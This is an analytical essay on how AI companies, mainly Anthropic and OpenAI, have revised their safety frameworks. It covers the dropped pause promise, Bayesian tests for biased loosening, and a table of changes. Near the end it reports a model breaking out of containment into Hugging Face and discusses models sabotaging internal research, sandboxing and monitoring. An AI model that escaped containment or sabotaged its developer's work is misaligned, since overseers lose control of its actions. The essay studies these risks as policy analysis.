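Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", the way Odysseus had himself tied up so he couldn't follow the Sirens. He holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. He had been pressing them about an older understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They disputed that the company had ever promised that, but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

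As proof, he cites a public exchange that began when someone complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted them, and said he was disappointed by "exceedingly lazy takes". In 2026 Hubinger explained that he had been describing the policy's conditions and had made no claim about whether Anthropic might later change them.

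Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a user asks whether LessWrong might share private messages, and he indignantly replies that the privacy policy forbids it. A week later he changes the policy and sends the messages to strangers. He could hardly defend himself by saying he had only described the policy at the time.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks Habryka took Hubinger's words out of context, while Mowshowitz finds them damning. Hubinger's defence works if one reads his reply literally. But the question was about what Anthropic would do, and few people would have concluded from his answer that the pause was provisional.

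Thomas's own admission is better evidence than Habryka's memory of private conversations, because Thomas supports the new policy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. He wrote that Anthropic's general tone, much of the first policy and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024 presented a far more "ironclad" view of the commitments than the third version reflects. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

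He was replying to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who argued that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Ó hÉigeartaigh alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

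Thomas thought that staff had probably dismissed critics in this way. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the intention was to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law. Since precise thresholds set years in advance turned out to work badly, he considered it partly a success that companies had tried them voluntarily before any government required them.

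There is less evidence that particular people relied on the promise. When aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of it, Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few details about who promised what and who acted on it. That was a fair challenge. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees reassuring him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and says the scaling policy later replaced that reassurance. Habryka adds that the policy gave employees social licence to work at Anthropic and got critics "off their back". Neither names anyone who took a job or withheld criticism because of the promise to pause.

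Habryka also believes the promise misdirected people far outside the company. About three years earlier, he says, people worried about AI could either press governments to slow it down directly or ask for conditional commitments. By his estimate, about 60% of the field's talent and funding went towards the second plan, much of it to evaluators such as METR. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka had also said that most of Anthropic's safety work revolved around the policy, but after Karnofsky objected, he lowered his estimate to perhaps 15 to 20%. Both figures are impressions, and Habryka changed the second substantially within one conversation.

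In a more concrete example from Habryka, people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, and he answered that China would steal the model weights. They disagreed because Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. If such conversations were common, the promise led people to underestimate the risk of theft. However, a commenter who had discussed security against state attackers with funders and policy researchers had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue such security, though the policy might have contributed.

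### Revising a requirement before it binds

In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later, as soon as "the bill comes due". The one exception he allows is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with the promise of an ethics board.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company activated despite the effort they required, look like another exception, so the word "every" is too strong. Mowshowitz counts them as a success but says the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

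The promise to pause fits the pattern better, since Anthropic's leaders thought it might soon bind. Thomas recalls that staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy the next month. The public learned of the change in February 2026, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board had approved it only "very recently".

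For about a year, Anthropic's published policy contained a promise that the person leading the revision was working to remove. Karnofsky cites the same year in his defence, arguing that the process was so long and laborious that nobody could accurately say Anthropic was free to revise the policy at any time. The procedure evidently slowed the staff down, but it gave people outside the company no warning, although the change was still only a proposal.

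The critics also object to who makes the decision. Habryka argues that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much money those leaders stood to make when the company went public. Mowshowitz puts little trust in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's board had to consult about changes.

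A conflict of interest is a reason to demand better evidence, but it doesn't show that the revision was wrong. The timing is also ambiguous, because a company learns most about a requirement when it starts preparing to meet it, so honest revisions would also tend to come shortly before the requirement takes effect. Karnofsky's account of preparing for ASL-4 is an example.

He asks people to judge such changes on their merits, and fewer critics refuse than one might expect. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still want to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund would also rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow, but they worry that other developers will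 treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a further objection to judging each promise afresh on its merits, comparing the promise to pause with nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate can prevent an attack only if the other side believes the country would carry it out even when retaliation no longer did any good. Likewise, a promise to pause might have restrained the race if rivals had believed Anthropic would keep it even when doing so hurt the company. This effect disappears once a company says it will pause only if that seems best at the time. But Karnofsky thinks some rivals would have welcomed the pause, and the commenter wasn't sure that even a credible promise would have prevented the race.

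Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable. Mowshowitz argues that people's anger when a company breaks a voluntary promise is what enforces it. He therefore wants Anthropic to stop calling its new goals commitments and say that it "intends" to meet them. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz rejected that wording. Habryka thought that after Karnofsky's post nobody could accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment if it missed a goal, because its staff would reply that it had never made one.

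Mowshowitz has also said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he will say publicly that he was wrong. The company has since announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next training run, which is probably too short to meet that standard.

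## Whether a predictable direction shows bias

Yudkowsky himself gave a name to the theorem behind the critics' inference. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), he pointed out that a rational person can't expect new evidence to move her belief, on average, in a direction she already knows. If H is a hypothesis and E is something she might observe, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

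The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. It has to equal her current belief. If she expected to end up more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a priest's 1631 account of witch trials in which judges treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt. A developer would make the same mistake if it treated every test result as a reason to loosen its safety framework. If a reassuring result is a reason to loosen the framework, the lack of one must be, on average, a reason to tighten it.

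Someone can predict the direction of an update without violating the theorem, although people often take it to rule this out. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why. Suppose someone about to read an election result is 99% sure that a candidate has won. She has a 99% chance of becoming more confident, but she would gain only one percentage point. In the other 1% of cases she would lose 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

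The theorem does limit large changes. A rational person's probability estimate never has more than a 50% chance of later doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can't rationally think it will probably raise that estimate to 4% later.

Carlsmith adds that people should usually expect evidence to favour what they already think likely. A developer that believes its models are safe should therefore expect a lot of mildly reassuring news and a small chance of very bad news. It might honestly loosen its policy nine times and tighten it once, provided the one tightening was large, so counting revisions isn't enough to show bias.

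### Why a cautious threshold tends to rise

The theorem applies to estimates, but a cautious developer sets a capability threshold below its estimate of where danger begins, because missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. This safety margin should shrink as the developer becomes more certain.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that danger begins at 100 on some scale of capability. Its uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20. It thinks a miss would cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. By the rule C / (C + L) from the discussion of costly thresholds, it should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. It therefore puts the threshold at the fifth percentile of its distribution:

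100 − 1.645 × 20 = 67.1.

Suppose the developer expects evidence that will halve the standard deviation to 10. It can't predict whether its best estimate will go up or down, so the expected value of that estimate is still 100. But it knows that the safety margin will shrink from 32.9 to 16.4, so it expects the new threshold to be 83.6. It can therefore predict that it will loosen its policy without having made any mistake.

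The developer won't always loosen the threshold. Before the evidence comes in, the future best estimate has a standard deviation of √(20² − 10²), or about 17.3. The threshold falls if the best estimate drops by more than 16.4, the amount that the smaller margin adds to the threshold. That happens about 17% of the time. The probability that five independent revisions of this kind would all loosen the threshold is 0.83⁵, or about 39%.

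A company that loosened its policy regardless of the evidence would loosen it in all five revisions. Five loosenings in a row therefore multiply the odds that a company is biased in this way by about 2.6. Someone who initially thought bias was as likely as not should end up about 72% confident of it, which is weak support for an accusation of bad faith.

The result depends heavily on how much the developer learns between revisions, and a run of loosenings is more suspicious when it learns little. If each round of evidence cut the standard deviation by only a tenth, an honest developer would tighten about 35% of the time and would have about an 11% chance of loosening five times in a row. Seeing five loosenings in a row would therefore raise the odds of bias almost ninefold.

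The calculation also treats the revisions as independent. If a company raises five thresholds because of one discovery, an observer learns little more than if it had raised one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February, and counting these as separate trials would be a mistake.

Revisions can also move in a predictable direction without bias when experience keeps passing without disaster. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gives the example of travelling down a river that may have a waterfall. Each mile without one is a reason to worry less, even if there is a waterfall at the end. In the illustration, suppose the developer releases a model at 65 without special safeguards and no harm follows. If the developer would have noticed any harm, it can rule out that danger begins below 65, and its threshold rises to about 73. It can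 then release a slightly stronger model and repeat the process.

Each of these steps is rational, and the developer will keep loosening its thresholds until something goes wrong. But the reasoning fails if the harm is slow or hard to see, or if safeguards prevented it.

### What the safety-margin defence requires

The defence works only if the first threshold was a *cautious* guess, and developers now tend to say only that they were guessing. A plain best guess has no safety margin to shrink, so in the illustration honest learning would tighten it half the time. If a threshold started too high, as some early critics thought OpenAI's were, learning should usually tighten it. Anthropic has a stronger claim to the defence because its 2023 policy set out a margin in effective compute.

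The size of the margin also limits how much loosening the defence can explain. In the illustration, even perfect knowledge would raise the threshold only from 67.1 to 100 on average. A developer that raised it to 120 would need evidence that the danger is smaller than it had estimated.

More importantly, the developer's uncertainty must have fallen. In Karnofsky's grey zone it mostly hasn't, at least for biological weapons. If the standard deviation is still 20, the expected threshold is still 67.1. A developer that finds its tests less informative than it assumed may even have to admit that it was overconfident. If it raised the standard deviation to 25, the threshold would fall to 58.9. Karnofsky's statement that the original proposal overestimated how much capability evaluations would reveal is therefore an argument for larger margins, if one considers only the risk.

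Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned a related idea into a statistical test. They proved that, with suitable measures of both, a rational person's beliefs move on average exactly as much as her uncertainty falls. In the illustration, the expected squared change in the best estimate is 300, which equals the fall in variance from 400 to 100. Someone who keeps making large changes to her beliefs while remaining just as uncertain is probably not responding properly to evidence. However, the test requires a record of probabilities, which a developer that publishes only its thresholds doesn't provide.

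Finally, the defence justifies moving a threshold but not removing the consequence of reaching it. After the evidence in the illustration, the developer no longer needs to stop at 70, but it still needs to stop at 90 if it lacks the required safeguards. The calculation doesn't justify replacing that pause with a report. A shrinking safety margin therefore can't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

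### When delay becomes more expensive

A threshold can also rise when the developer learns nothing new about the danger but comes to believe that a needless pause would be much more harmful than it had thought. Suppose it now considers a miss only four times as bad as a false alarm. Under the rule, it acts when the chance of danger exceeds 1/5, so it moves the threshold from the 5th percentile to the 20th, which is 83.2.

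| Illustration | Standard deviation | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Chance that danger begins below the threshold | Expected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 19 | 5% | 67.1 |
| Uncertainty halves | 10 | 19 | 5% | 83.6 |
| Uncertainty grows | 25 | 19 | 5% | 58.9 |
| Delay costs more | 20 | 4 | 20% | 83.2 |

Someone who saw only the new threshold could hardly tell the developer that had halved its uncertainty from the one that had become more worried about delay. The first still accepts a 5% chance that danger begins below its threshold, while the second now accepts 20%. The public has good reason to care about that difference, and developers could make it visible by stating the chance they accept.

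Williams and Freund report competition and perverse incentives as the two main reasons for the third version of Anthropic's safety framework. Both concern the drawbacks of acting. They may be good reasons, but neither is new evidence about how dangerous the models are.

A developer can also learn honestly about the drawbacks of pausing, but conservation of expected evidence applies to those estimates too. A company that expected in 2023 to have far more customers and stronger competitors by 2026 could foresee that pausing would hurt it more by then, and it should have allowed for this when it made the promise. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update", so that drawback, at least, was visible well before the revision. The asymmetry argument is strongest here, because critics can ask why the company didn't account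 for a drawback it could foresee.

The answer also depends on how the developer weighs its own losses against other people's. The developer would bear much of the loss from a pause, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. If it gives its own losses more weight than other people's, it will choose a higher threshold than the public would, even if its risk estimates are honest.

### Companies revise the thresholds that stop them

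Companies are more likely to revise thresholds that are too low than thresholds that are too high. A threshold that is too low eventually delays a model that the staff believe is safe, and someone asks whether the threshold makes sense. If a threshold is too high, it doesn't delay any models, so the company may not notice the error until a model does harm.

Suppose a company has 100 thresholds and, by chance, half are too low and half are too high. It reviews 40 of the 50 that are too low, because they restrict its work, and only 5 of the 50 that are too high. Every review is honest and corrects the error. The public sees 45 revisions, and 40 of them (89%) loosen a threshold.

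Critics would be wrong to conclude from this record that the reviewers were biased, because the selection effect weakens the evidence of dishonesty. But it also gives outsiders a different reason to worry. The company still has 55 incorrect thresholds, and 45 of them are too high. Although every revision was right, the company has made its policy as a whole too permissive by correcting mostly the errors that inconvenienced it.

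The selection effect still applies to Anthropic's promise to pause. No model had triggered the pause when Anthropic revised the promise, but preparing for the higher thresholds had exposed the problem.

Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should have waited until the last possible moment to change its policy, in case the safeguards worked out, and decided it shouldn't have. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that a last-minute change would do more to encourage a race to the bottom than "a principled revision." He also thought the last moment might come soon. Conservation of expected evidence supports his view of the timing, because someone who already expects to abandon a requirement shouldn't keep presenting it as their plan. This principle doesn't establish whether abandoning the requirement was right.

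Critics are also selective, writing long posts about a promise that a company has dropped but seldom about a test that it has made slightly stricter. A fair count of the changes would have to start from the safety frameworks themselves.

### Learning before irreversible harm

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar problem of how cautious to be when harm is permanent but knowledge is improving. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that preserving the land has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, if people may learn more about what the land is worth.

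An invented example shows how it arises. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case releasing it is worth 10, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it is worth −30. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Suppose the developer can instead wait and find out whether the model is dangerous, but the delay reduces the value by 1. The developer will then release the model only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. The developer should therefore wait, even though releasing the model now has a positive average value.

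If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, and the developer should release the model now. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as necessary conditions for this kind of value. In the grey zone, a developer that can't reduce its uncertainty has no shrinking safety margin to justify a looser threshold, and its critics can't justify a pause as a way to learn more. A pause might still be worthwhile if it gave the developer time to build safeguards.

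The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the 1974 paper assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. AI fits this assumption only in part. During a pause, a developer can run a laboratory trial on an existing model, but it can't test a stronger model that it hasn't built. The argument for waiting weakens as more of the information can come only from building and releasing models.

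Even when information does arrive on its own, the expectation of learning doesn't always justify more caution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two model societies that consume something that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over two periods. Both start with the same beliefs, but one expects better scientific information before the second period. That society has a reason to consume more now, because it will be able to adapt later, but also a reason to consume less, because its later exposure will depend more strongly on the news, which makes the future riskier.

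Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the value that society places on consumption in the second period. Society's risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and its prudence, which measures how much it saves when the future becomes riskier, is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption now only if P is at least 2A. For a common family of value functions, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ measures aversion to risk, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

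Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition holds. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not undo their exposure. With γ = 2, the overall effect could be to raise or lower early consumption.

Gollier and colleagues also cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that precautions can be irreversible too. A society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is small can't immediately get its money back. Karnofsky's argument about rivals is similar, since a company that pauses needlessly may never regain its position. Applying this economics to AI means considering both kinds of irreversible loss, although human extinction would be much harder to recover from than a lost lead.

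This work gives the developers some support. When the conditions hold, a sensible society starts out strict because it expects to learn more, and it can relax if the news is good. But in the model a single society makes the decision and bears all the consequences, while an AI company competes with others and bears only some of them. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, even where they would be efficient. Their explanation agrees with Karnofsky's view of what companies will do on their own, but it gives no reason to think the result is good for everyone else.

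Gollier and colleagues suggest that precautionary rules might also protect society against opportunistic decision-makers who know more than the public or whom the public can't monitor well, but they leave this idea to later research. Most of the critics wanted the promise to pause for roughly this reason. A rule with that purpose has to be hard for the decision-maker to relax, even when the decision-maker says it has learned something.

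## What the revisions changed, and in which direction

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. Most of the larger revisions loosened some requirements and tightened others, so classifying individual changes is more useful than classifying whole versions.

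Anthropic keeps the best record of its revisions, with a changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that explains most of the changes since 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the main changes of that year but leaves some out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety policies, compared the old and new texts and reported some that OpenAI left out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's stricter practice since the summer of 2026.

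### A rule for classifying the changes

A change counts as a loosening if a developer could comply with the new text while breaking the old one, and as a tightening if the reverse is true. The table marks a change as disputed if both are true or if the answer depends on how one reads the text. These labels don't depend on whether the change was wise or whether the company had followed the old requirement.

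"Yes" in the evidence column means the developer cited something it had observed about how dangerous its models were. "Argument only" means it made a claim about danger without such an observation. The last column gives a nearby launch or other event that bears on the revision's timing.

| Revision | What changed | Direction | Reason given | Evidence about risk | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
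| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 2024 | Threshold: self-replication leads to more testing, no longer to ASL-3 | Loosened | ASL-3 not needed at that level | Argument only | 7 days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Threshold: ability to advance AI research added | Tightened | Progress could outpace testing | Argument only | As above |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Testing interval: from three months to six | Loosened | Frequent tests were less thorough | No | As above |
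| Anthropic 2.0 | Testing margin: fixed sixfold buffer dropped | Loosened | Science too immature to set it | No | As above |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Testing: a case that the model is far from the threshold replaces preset tests | Disputed | Preset tests may miss risks or be too strict | No | As above |
| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Consequence: safeguards may depend on what rivals adopt | Loosened | One company's safeguards protect society little | No | 1 day before Gemini 2.0 Pro |
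| Anthropic 2.1, Mar 2025 | Threshold: help for state weapons programmes added | Tightened | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | No | 7 weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | Testing: promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Loosened | Unnecessary complexity | No | As above |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Scope: persuasion removed | Loosened | Other policies cover it | No | 1 day before o3 |
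| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Safeguard: protection against misaligned models inside the company added | Tightened | None specific | No | As above |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Oversight: outside audits made optional | Loosened | None specific | No | As above |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Consequence: requirements may fall if a rival is careless | Loosened | Rivals can change the risk | No | As above |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Safeguard: ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Loosened | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Argument only | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 |
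| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Threshold: harmful manipulation added | Tightened | Models could change beliefs on a large scale | Argument only | 8 weeks before Gemini 3 |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 2026 | Consequence: promise to pause removed | Loosened | Careless rivals would set the pace | No | Same month as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Threshold: lower of two AI research thresholds dropped | Loosened | None specific | No | 2 weeks after Anthropic called it hard to rule out |
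| Anthropic 3.0 | Oversight: Risk Reports and public goals required | Tightened | Transparency | No | Same month as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, Apr and July 2026 | Threshold: faster AI progress defined more narrowly | Disputed | To capture runaway self-improvement | No | 4 months before Anthropic declared it met |
| Anthropic 3.2, Apr 2026 | Oversight: Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review | Tightened | None specific | No | No clear link |
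| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold: novel chemical and biological weapons redefined | Disputed | To track the threat better | No | 2 weeks before the system card for Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Oversight: fewer employees need see unredacted Risk Reports | Loosened | Sensitive information in a growing company | No | Shortly before the August Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Aug–Nov 2026 | Safeguard: frontier training cut off from the internet, with more monitoring | Tightened in practice | Sandboxes alone did not contain a model | Yes | Around the release of Astra |

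Twelve of these 22 changes loosened a framework, seven tightened one, and three are disputed. These totals are rough because they depend on which changes one considers important and how finely one divides them.

Several revisions came within days of a launch. Companies launch models so often that some of this suspicious-looking timing would occur by chance. Preparing for a launch also forces staff to apply the policy, which is when they are most likely to find its faults.

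### The first tests and their margins

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy loosened one requirement. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of the five self-replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. The new version turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it now believed these abilities didn't require ASL-3 safeguards.

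This is how the developers say revision should work. The claim is also plausible, since a model that can write a worm for machines with almost no defenses may be far from surviving on its own. But the changelog cites no test result or incident that led Anthropic to change its view.

Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal staff estimates of how much a model's results would improve with further training. It said the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. That reason is harder to accept, because greater uncertainty calls for a larger margin.

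The new version also required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This could be stricter than a preset test, because a sceptical reviewer might reject the case even if the model stayed below the cutoff on every test. It could also be more lenient, because the company both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

The longer testing interval has a better justification. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late and said the delay had improved them. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A six-month interval allows more careful work, but it lets a model improve for longer before anyone checks it.

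### ASL-3 security and insiders

In October 2024, the only insiders Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. In version 2.2, which it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

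Anthropic gave a separate argument for each kind of danger that required the standard:

- With chemical and biological weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the protections across many questions, was a likelier cause than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they did not change the risk much.
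- With models that automate AI research, it feared that the model itself would sabotage work inside the company. Nobody has to steal a model for that to happen.

The argument about sabotage is sound within its limits. The one about weapons is weaker, because the number of possible thieves matters less than the harm one of them could do. If an employee published the weights, anyone could get a copy and Anthropic could never withdraw it, whereas the company can fix a jailbreak after discovering it. Such a theft may be very unlikely, but Anthropic didn't estimate its probability.

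Anthropic could also have made both arguments seven months earlier, when it last decided which attackers the standard should cover, and it named nothing it had learned since. Karnofsky later called protection against sophisticated employees unrealistic in the time available, which explains the timing better than a discovery about risk would. Of all the changes in the table, this one comes closest to what the critics describe, because the company narrowed a demanding requirement just before it had to meet it.

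### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language for the competitive reasons Karnofsky set out.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic now recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 to the whole industry, instead of requiring it of itself at the policy's next level.

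The current text still includes promises to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. They cover two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
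- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite. Clear leads are also rare. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The promises are therefore least likely to apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and since April 2026 its policy has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit.

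Williams and Freund were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. But they point out that the new policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

### The changing threshold for AI research

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that had received less attention than the pause. Anthropic's earlier policy had two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals.

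On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. It added that confidently ruling the level out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy kept only the higher level and dropped the duty to write the affirmative case.

The timing supports the critics, but Anthropic gained less from the change than it might appear, because it was freed from a formal duty but continued much of the work. It had already promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new policy also requires Risk Reports covering models that might sabotage the company's work.

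Anthropic then redefined the remaining level twice. In April it specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in what models can do. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic illustrates the rate with effective compute. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, two normal years of growth happen in one year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

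This is a high threshold. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, making them nine times as efficient in a year, and computing power still tripled, effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate (27 = 9^1.5). For effective compute to grow 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient.

In July Anthropic added that the level would not be reached if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other factors slowing research might continue to offset AI's contribution. This rule makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could do most of a company's research without reaching the level, as long as the overall pace stayed the same.

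Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The definition allows this because it counts doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The promises to delay and the rule on outside review depend on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so the two statements leave some doubt about whether either now applies.

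Anthropic would hardly have made this announcement if it had narrowed the definition to avoid meeting it. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest once such a finding no longer forced it to stop. The episode fits his prediction, but it also shows that the finding now has much smaller consequences for the company.

### OpenAI's tightening in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework did not yet specify those safeguards. OpenAI had to work them out in August 2026, when tests raised the possibility that Astra had reached that level and after another model had broken into Hugging Face.

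On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which, according to Axios, dated from 2023. It promised to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and to strengthen them as it scaled up the later stages of training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite both to the breach and to Astra nearing the Critical level. OpenAI denied that it was only reacting to the breach.

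OpenAI had made extensive changes by November. It now considers it irresponsible to train its frontier models with live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes with restricted privileges, places those inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from outside networks. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. The company monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and a model must pass a safety review before internal use and another before release to customers. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

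OpenAI adopted these measures, which took time and money, because a model had got past its earlier containment. They are the best counterexample to the claim that companies only loosen their safety frameworks.

However, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. Until it does, much of the tightening consists of practices the company describes in posts. OpenAI could relax those practices without amending the framework, and outsiders would have no earlier text to compare them with.

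The Critical rating also permits more than it once did. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rated Critical and designed to find security flaws and turn them into working attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix.

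Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI planned to check this by rerunning its tests on the safeguarded model. A model designed to break into software would probably have failed that check. The 2025 framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so limiting access to vetted customers can be enough.

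Stein-Perlman thought the old check was confused, because a safeguarded model may pass a test and still be jailbroken. The newer approach is more sensible in that respect, and giving such a model to defenders may well make software safer. But OpenAI also replaced a limit that outsiders could check with a standard that it interprets itself.

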